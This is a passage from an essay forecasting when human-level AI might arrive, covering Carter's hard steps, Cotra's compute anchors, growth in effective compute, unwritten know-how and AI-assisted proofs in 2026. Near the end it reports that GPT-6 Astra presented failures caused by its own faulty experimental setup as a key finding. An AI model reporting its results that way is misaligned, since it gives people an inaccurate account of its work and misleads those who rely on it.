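Shulman and Bostrom describe limits to this evidence. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and perhaps some less visible feature that made larger brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but they all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had. The animals also shared the luck of living on Earth. The extinction of the dinosaurs may have helped crows and elephants as much as it helped us. And an octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be extended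 to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended to run a business.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This might mean the last stretch is hard. It might also mean that the first species to get there prevents others from following, since people now fill the role of dominant tool-user and have driven many other species to extinction.

### Carter's hard steps

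In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. Evolution and the burning of the Sun have no obvious connection, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star takes to burn out. Carter thought the typical time was probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. He therefore concluded that it is much longer and that intelligence is rare. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to produce it late, as Earth did.

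He explained this with what are now called hard steps, which evolution must take to produce observers but which would usually take longer than the planet has. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to having one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most attempts fail. In the rare successes, each of the three hardest locks takes about a quarter of an hour on average, because anyone who spent much longer ran out of time. This would still be true if one of them normally took a million years. So the time evolution took over a hard step doesn't measure how hard the step was, which undermines a premise of Brooks's 1991 argument. Life's early start on Earth has a similar explanation. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) points out that if later steps are slow, observers will appear only on planets where the earlier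 steps happened soon enough.

The time Earth has left limits the number of hard steps. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Suppose Earth has been around for 4.5 billion years and will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets that produce observers within those 5.6 billion years, the share that do so as early as Earth did is (4.5/5.6)^*n*. That is 80 per cent with one hard step, just over a fifth with seven, and about 1 per cent with twenty. Shulman gives a range of zero to seven. Carter first proposed one or two, when he thought Earth had another five billion years, and revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

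For AI, the timing of these steps matters more. They should be scattered across the whole history of life, so two rarely come close together. If there were five and the last was the appearance of humans, the chance that any of the other four happened in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is about 4 × 6/4,500, or half a per cent. Engineers already have computers, so they can ignore early steps such as the genetic code, but one late step could still be a serious obstacle. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) recounts that Carter's two original candidates were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If he was right about the second, engineers might build something like a chimpanzee's mind and then be stuck for a long time.

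In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which many researchers take as a sign that it was improbable. But the first group to make a breakthrough may have left no room for a second, or changed the planet so much that nothing could repeat it. Other groups may have made the same breakthrough and died out. For example, the ancestor of algae and plants acquired its photosynthetic parts from bacteria over a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same 90 to 140 million years ago, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had died out early enough, biologists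 would probably think that this kind of acquisition had happened only once.

Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the slow build-up of oxygen in the atmosphere. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest places where people live permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason why we should have been greatly delayed, and the slow build-up of oxygen would be such a reason.

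Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen may itself have been unlikely. If they are right, Carter's reason for thinking intelligence is rare no longer holds, but that isn't evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Their account also weakens the evolution claim, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere.

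### From possible to soon

Uncertainty about how easily evolution finds intelligence doesn't affect whether human-level AI is possible. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one of 10^1000 planets, physical processes produced human brains, so a machine could have the same abilities unless brains depend on something that no machine can reproduce. Engineers also have a working example, which evolution lacked. They can dissect brains, record from them and copy what works, so even if evolution needed luck to produce the human brain, engineers don't need the same luck.

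Chalmers came to rely more on brain simulation than on evolution. In a reply to his critics, also called *The Singularity*, he leans towards self-indication and accepts octopuses as evidence that intelligence evolves easily, but his main argument is that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. If intelligence also needs a body and a culture, he says, engineers can build those in too.

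Chalmers's conservative timetable runs to 2300, the same year as Brooks's forecast. He allows until the end of this century to simulate brain cells and their connections well, another century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and one more for a body and surroundings. He calls these estimates "seat-of-the-pants" and expects human-level AI sooner. In 2010 he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

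In 1978 Moravec calculated that computers were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years and suggested that machines might equal people in the 1980s, so his date didn't come from evolution either. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo filed at Stanford under the initials of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already challenged this reasoning. It expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suggests that existing computers might be enough if people knew how to program them.

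Measuring hardware worked better for flight. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a forecaster who expected aeroplanes once engines could match bird muscle in power for their weight, and a sceptic who replied, much like the 1903 editorial, that evolution had needed billions of generations to make birds. The historical data on engines support the forecaster. A similar forecast for AI would require knowing how much computing power human-level intelligence needs.

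## How much of evolution's computation must be repeated

Years are a poor measure of what engineers would have to repeat, because a computer can run the same process quickly or slowly. The number of arithmetic operations is the same at any speed, so forecasters convert the history of nervous systems into FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. They measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, or FLOP per second. Someone who knows how many FLOP evolution used, and how fast engineers' computing power is growing, can work out when engineers would have enough to repeat the whole process.

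The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Cotra's method treats computing power as a key bottleneck. In the 1976 memo filed under John McCarthy's initials, the bottleneck was a lack of ideas instead. But the amount of computing power needed matters even if ideas are scarce, because engineers with enough of it to rerun evolution wouldn't need to know how to design a mind.

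### From neurons to operations

Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons in the world because breeding for intelligence means testing how well each candidate thinks, and most of the computing would go to simulating brains. Their estimate therefore leaves out microbes, which outnumber insects by hundreds of billions to one but have no neurons.

There are about 10^19 insects. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. This is probably too high, because most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They then multiplied by ten to include other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, which gave 10^25. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million humans, and they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

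Replaying a billion years in one year means running all these neurons a billion times faster than they ran in life. If one neuron costs *c* FLOP/s at normal speed, the computer needs

10^25 × 10^9 × *c* = 10^34 × *c* FLOP/s.

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^41 × *c* FLOP, where *c* depends on how closely the program imitates a real neuron.

| Type of neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron (*c*) | Speed needed to replay evolution in a year (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
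|---|---|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical signals | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic signals in each part of the cell | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. It would require simulating each neuron with 0.001 FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes, but their least demanding neuron model needs about one per second. The corrected range is 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP in total.

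The correction strengthens the conclusion that engineers can't simply replay evolution. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would take about 120 years to reach 10^34 FLOP/s and nearly 190 years to reach 10^44. Those timescales would fit a mild version of the long-timescale view, but only if engineers had to replay evolution in full and computing power grew no faster.

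### Cotra's high and low estimates

Cotra wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as AGI, but forecasters often use her numbers for both.

Her high estimate of the computation needed is the evolution anchor, which covers everything that nervous systems computed in our evolutionary past. She estimated that all the animals alive at one time together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. She multiplied that by a billion years, which she took as about 10^16 seconds, and got 10^41 FLOP. (A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters here.) Her total is near the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, although they counted mostly insects and she counted mostly nematodes, which are tiny worms.

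Scott Alexander's 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in Astral Codex Ten, puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP. This appears to be a slip. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, quotes Cotra's figure as 10^41, which is also the product of her two factors. A different calculation could easily give 10^45, though. Cotra took a human brain to run at about 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^4 per neuron. If all of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons ran at that rate, the total over a billion years would be about 3 × 10^45.

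The low estimate, the lifetime anchor, is the computation one human brain does while growing up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. But a newborn's brain already has a structure that took a very long time to evolve, so 10^24 FLOP is enough only if engineers can start from an equally good structure.

The two anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^17. Most of Cotra's other estimates fall between them. These assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and differ in how long it must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. She also assigned a 10 per cent probability to all her estimates being much too low. The spread is too wide for the method to give a precise date, but Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends it as a way to set limits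 on when AI might arrive.

### How far off 10^41 could be

The evolution anchor is a reliable upper limit only if it leaves out nothing important, and it leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Evolution could test animals in the real world, while engineers would have to simulate one, and 10^41 FLOP covers only the brains. Following a criticism by Nuño Sempere, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation the environment would need, but found it too hard to make progress. It could easily exceed the computation for the brains if most of the animals are worms, because a few hundred neurons need very little computation and wet soil is complicated to simulate.

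Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating nature down to the smallest particles is infeasible. Engineers could avoid simulation by breeding robots in the real world, but the robots would live at normal speed, so important steps might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence, and AI programs already learn in much simpler surroundings, such as games and symbolic mathematics. A program might also test an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life, which would reduce the computation needed to simulate brains as well as their surroundings.

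The estimate also assumes that evolution would produce intelligence on the first attempt, which we cannot confirm because of the selection effect. If only one planet in a thousand produced intelligence, engineers would need about a thousand runs, which would raise the estimate by three orders of magnitude.

Shulman and Bostrom, however, say that by avoiding natural selection's waste, engineers might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, "for aught we know". If evolution's total was 10^41 FLOP, saving 5 orders of magnitude would leave 10^36 FLOP, and saving 10 would leave 10^31. Saving 25 would leave 10^16, which is hard to believe, since a single modern AI chip can do that much computation in one second to two minutes. A saving that large is more plausible if the true total was near the top of the corrected range, because it would then leave about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

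Ahuja and Schmidt tried a different way to limit the total, starting from the energy Earth receives from sunlight. Erdil had already converted this energy into FLOP using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy a computation can use. Animals are much less efficient than that, so Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, and then of the whole body. This gave upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, four to six orders of magnitude below the one from Landauer's principle.

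These bounds must also depend on how little sunlight powers nervous systems. Over a billion years, Earth receives about 5 × 10^33 joules of sunlight. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, so brains using all that energy would do nearly 3 × 10^47 FLOP. For the total to be around 10^40, less than a millionth of the energy can have gone into animals' computation. That is plausible, because plants capture well under 1 per cent of sunlight, animals eat only some of what plants produce, and most animals use little of their energy on nerves.

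Ahuja and Schmidt call their report a draft, and their lowest bound is only five times smaller than Cotra's figure. The uncertainty about evolution's waste and luck is far larger than that difference. The calculation from sunlight supports 10^41 as a rough estimate of the computation animals' nervous systems performed, but it doesn't show how much of that computation engineers would have to repeat.

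### What engineers have used so far

A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote, this was about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime anchor. According to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. If each chip did about 10^14 useful FLOP/s, the training compute was roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the lifetime anchor.

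In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives figures on the progress of the company's Claude models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Many used far less, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Even 10^26 FLOP is 15 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

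This shows that AI can write large programs and do advanced mathematics without anything like evolution's total computation. It shows the same about AGI only if these models count as AGI, and they probably don't if AGI must cover virtually all cognitive work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse than they are at judging which goals to pursue.

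If current models aren't AGI, the record doesn't rule out a requirement of 10^41, but it does make one less likely. If the requirement were that large, current systems would have acquired expert mathematics and programming with less than a million-billionth of the necessary computation, and almost all the rest would be needed for the cognitive abilities they still lack.

Part of the gap also comes from counting different things. The evolution anchor includes every lineage that died out, while training compute covers a single run that worked. A fair comparison would add the company's experiments, its abandoned models and the computing it used to generate training data. Kaplan thinks such work is why compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research. But even if this work took a thousand times as much computing as the final run, the gap would still be 12 orders of magnitude.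 Engineers can also skip some of evolution's work because the models learn from human writing.

The lifetime anchor, a childhood's worth of computation, now looks too low. If GPT-4 wasn't AGI, that much computation is not enough with the methods OpenAI used. Either brains learn more from each operation or their genes give them a better start.

Kaplan's data also weaken the link between computation and ability, on which all the anchors depend. He compares models by pretraining loss, the average penalty for a model's predictions of the next token. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability, mainly because of better reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, so a forecaster who looked only at pretraining would have ranked it higher, but it scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic tested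 its own and OpenAI's models under different conditions, so small differences between the companies mean little, but the pattern within each company is clear enough.

### Why Cotra's forecast was too late

Cotra's forecast gave a median date in the early 2050s. Alexander now thinks that is much too late, and blames the growth rates she assumed more than her biological estimates.

The relevant quantity is effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently engineers use it. If a company doubles the size of a training run and also finds a method that needs only a third as many operations, its effective compute grows sixfold. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. From 2020 to 2025 it grew 10.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data that Astral Codex Ten takes from a review by John Crox. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and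 140,000-fold growth.

The amount of computing grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than the 2.8-fold that Cotra's figures imply. The larger error was about algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets engineers get the same result from less computing. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve about 1.3-fold a year, but it improved threefold. This error accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the assumed and actual growth rates of computing and efficiency combined.

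Cotra had based her assumption mainly on a study of AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognising images. By 2019, engineers could match AlexNet's accuracy with a forty-fourth of the computing, so the amount they needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving about every two and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on improving results on a well-defined image test, but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

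Algorithmic efficiency may be improving faster than threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on one scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress to better algorithms. With the same growth in hardware, that share would be a little under half at Epoch AI's threefold rate and nearly 60 per cent at a sixfold rate. Kaplan makes the strongest claim, that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

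The evolution anchor contributed very little to the error. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized network that needs hours or days to learn how well it did gives almost the same date. So a forecaster who drops evolution still has to estimate how fast effective compute will grow.

### Closing a gap of 15 orders of magnitude

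Suppose AGI needs 10^41 FLOP and engineers start from 10^26. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, they need 15/log₁₀ *g* years to close the gap. That is about 15 years at the 10.7-fold annual growth of 2020 to 2025, and about 27 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected.

This calculation slightly overstates the wait, because Cotra defined her anchors as the computation needed with 2020 methods. Threefold annual gains in efficiency from 2020 to 2026 multiply to about 700, so 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to nearly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That leaves a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude.

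| Yearly growth in effective compute | What would give this rate | Years to close 15 orders of magnitude | Years to close 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | Growth continues as in 2020–2025 | 15 | 12 |
| 3.6-fold | Growth slows to what Cotra expected | 27 | 22 |
| 2.5-fold | Computing grows as fast as recent AI chip sales, and methods stop improving | 38 | 30 |
| 1.3-fold | Methods improve at Cotra's assumed rate, and the amount of computing stops growing | 130 | 105 |
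| 1.035-fold | Growth falls to 3.5 per cent a year | 1,000 | 800 |

The shortest times in the table are not realistic forecasts. Current AI chips do very roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would take about 10^29 joules, or a billion years of the world's electricity generation at today's rate. More efficient chips and more power stations can close only part of the gap, and better algorithms would have to close the rest. If hardware supplied five of the 15 orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress at threefold a year would need 21 years to supply the other ten.

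Hardware is growing more slowly than effective compute did. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The leading companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They probably still have less than half, but Epoch AI points out that once they have most of them, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Total spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars.

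Transformer describes how this affected OpenAI in 2025. Each earlier GPT model had needed roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP. That run would have occupied at least 200,000 of the company's estimated 500,000 chips, probably for months, and OpenAI also needed its chips for experiments and serving customers. It instead used less computing for GPT-5's pretraining than for GPT-4.5's. Josh You of Epoch AI calls it unrealistic to expect a model a hundred times larger every two years, because companies would have to expand their computing tenfold each year. He thinks one every three years might be feasible.

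Algorithmic progress could also slow down if training runs stop growing, because some methods improve efficiency more in larger runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient in one of 10^25 FLOP. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time. Anthropic also considers a future in which progress levels off because larger models bring smaller gains or because chips and electricity run short. It thinks this is unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far.

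A slowdown would lengthen the wait, but only a severe one would produce the longest forecasts. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year for five more years and then only 1.3-fold a year, engineers would close the full 15 orders of magnitude in a little over 90 years. For the wait to last a thousand years, growth would have to fall almost at once to about 3.5 per cent a year and stay there. If growth stopped, engineers would never reach 10^41 FLOP, and they could build AGI only if it needs much less.

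## Whether AI systems can inherit human culture and add to it

AGI may need far less computation than evolution used, because people have already written down so much of what they know. How much time this saves depends on what a machine can do with that record. A machine might learn everything in it and still lack the know-how that nobody wrote down. Or it might learn everything people know but add nothing that later systems could build on, in which case AI would stop roughly where human culture is now.

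### Results without the history

Kayak makers in West Greenland spent 50 years improving Jens Reimer's keel, but a page of text can describe the finished design. A model trained on text gets millions of such pages. It doesn't have to build the versions that failed, and most of them never appear in its training text.

A model that reliably multiplies six-digit numbers must have learned a method rather than memorised the answers, because there are about 800 billion pairs of such numbers and most of their products appear in no book. People took thousands of years to develop long multiplication, but their worked examples are enough for a training program to find weights that carry it out.

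Models also inherit knowledge from more fields than people do, since a mathematician can master only a few in a lifetime and a model trains on all of them at once. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May 2026, the mathematician Tim Gowers said it had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. Anthropic likewise credits decades of earlier research for a result Claude produced that August.

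No system has reached research mathematics without training on human writing, so Levy seems to be right that machines need human culture, at least for this kind of work. But the systems that have reached it acquired that culture in months of training, so any delay of centuries would have to come from what the written record leaves out.

### Know-how that never reaches the page

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins described an example in *The TEA Set* (1974). Several British laboratories tried to copy a new kind of gas laser developed in Canada. None succeeded from written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working laser. Even the people who passed on the design didn't always know which details mattered, much as a cook may not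 know why bitter manioc needs soaking. A model that had read every paper on these lasers would have been in the same position as the laboratories that failed.

A lot of unrecorded know-how is manual skill. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of nine leading models, each controlling a simulated humanoid robot, could get any laundry into a washing machine, even after five practice runs at each task. The models were much better at walking around a warehouse than at grasping things.

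Office work depends on unrecorded know-how too. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested leading models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly. They asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the organisation's style. The model didn't learn from the examples what to leave out, and it produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one.

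Guessing what someone wants is another skill people learn mostly without instruction. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI blogger thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence but very low in wisdom, because it can solve extremely hard problems yet misjudge what the user was asking for.

But a machine may still be able to learn know-how that nobody has written down from the traces it leaves. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the model learned from the code of the keyboard's two control apps how to light individual keys and detect movements of the knob and joystick, then produced six working games on the first try.

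Machines will have to learn skills that have left no traces by watching people or practising. This could take years, but it's hard to see how it would take centuries. Suppose a thousand trades involve important unrecorded skills, and a machine needs five years to learn each trade, about as long as an apprentice does. One machine would need 5,000 years to learn them all in turn, but a thousand copies could each learn one trade in five years. Engineers could then train a single model on everything the copies had recorded. People can't combine their skills this way, because a plumber can't pass a skill directly to a surgeon.

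The calculation assumes that employers would admit the machines, that robot bodies are good enough to practise with, and that training can combine so many skills without losing any. None of these is certain. Hospitals and nuclear plants would probably be slow to admit a beginner of any kind. Unrecorded know-how is therefore a serious objection to the forecast that AI will take over all human work within a few years. Collins's laser builders show that it affects science as well as manual trades. It is much weaker support for a forecast of AGI in 2300.

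### Games without instructions

Some tasks are new to everyone, so there is no know-how to inherit. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI systems handle such tasks. It consists of simple computer games that come without instructions. The games involve no language and require no knowledge beyond basics such as what an object is. A player has to try moves, notice what changes, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people.

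When the foundation launched the test, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by thezvi. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also by thezvi, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

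This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat their training text, which contains no solutions to a game that its designers have kept private. It doesn't show that models generally learn new things as well as people do. The format had been public for eight months, and developers could have trained their models on similar games. Hong and colleagues point out that AI systems sometimes learn to do well on a benchmark the way a school student learns to pass a particular exam.

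The difference between Astra's two scores fits Chollet's view that intelligence depends on a mind's surroundings as well as the mind itself. The same model gained almost 30 points when its surroundings changed, just as a person does better with pencil and paper, but engineers made this change within months.

### The mathematics of 2026

Proving a new theorem adds to culture, unlike solving a puzzle that someone else designed. AI systems proved new theorems repeatedly in 2026. The table lists four results that mathematicians had sought for decades or longer.

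| Result | What AI did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false (May) | An internal OpenAI model found the disproof | The problem, advanced mathematics that the model used, and checking by nine outside mathematicians |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions (by July) | Anthropic's Fable helped to find a counterexample | The problem and earlier work on it |
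| The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is true (early November) | A system running an unreleased Anthropic model found a proof on the third day of a run | The problem and the research system built around the model |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | Claude supplied key steps of the proof | The problem, the overall approach and part of the argument |

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, but the OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than his conjecture allows.

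The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if a certain quantity calculated from a map's rates of change is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first. One map that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute the conjecture. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

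A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about a function that begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

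and that mathematicians extend to values of *s* where this sum has no finite total. Apart from some easily described exceptions, the hypothesis says that every *s* at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly one half. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is wrong by not much more than √*x*, which for a trillion is a million.

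Anthropic reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros whose real part is very close to 1. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

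Alpöge's part was substantial. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement about a simpler counterpart of the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for the whole numbers themselves. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts it had worked out. According to Quanta Magazine, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

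The Riemann proof is a good example of the partnership that defenders of joint development have in mind, but it doesn't show that partnership is necessary. An automated run produced the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, and the people involved had mainly set the problem and built the system.

### New ideas or old ones combined

A defender of the culture claim might reply that these systems only recombine ideas people already had, which is partly true of the quasi-Riemann proof. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof uses many things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The full Riemann proof, he said, seemed at first glance to use completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it is new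 theory and how much uses existing techniques.

The answer matters because many mathematicians had expected the problem to require a new theory. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Tao told an interviewer in March 2026 that people prize such problems because they are fairly sure solving them will take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. If Claude solved the problem with existing tools, then human culture already contained most of a solution that people had overlooked.

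Alessandro Maria Masullo may have found one independently. Months before Alpöge's announcement, he had shared his work on a proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians. They are still working through a 900-page draft. If the proof is correct, a person reached the same result from the same human knowledge at about the same time.

But the objection that machines only recombine existing ideas is weak, even if it is accurate. According to Boyd and colleagues, human culture also grows mostly through small changes to existing tools and new combinations of them. If that counts as adding to culture, it should count for machines too. A stronger objection would be that machines can't invent new concepts, such as negative numbers, that make further discoveries possible. Mathematicians call this theory building, and nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof contains any.

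### Where nothing can check the answer

Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. This kind of checking allows a model to be wrong very often. Suppose that only one in a thousand of its attempts at a step is correct. If a program rejects all the bad ones, the chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

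Without a checker, someone who picks one attempt at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a good one.

Most research has no such checker, and AI is noticeably worse at this kind of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 met an average of 82 per cent of the standard and Astra 65 per cent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

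Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round of this study, published in October, gave six models 11 tasks. A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows the risk of relying on a first attempt. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have noticed the faulty setup and rerun the experiment.

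Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. This is a small set of tasks from one organisation, and the models are improving quickly. The best average in October was 65 per cent. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one go, and its staff now partly automate that step.

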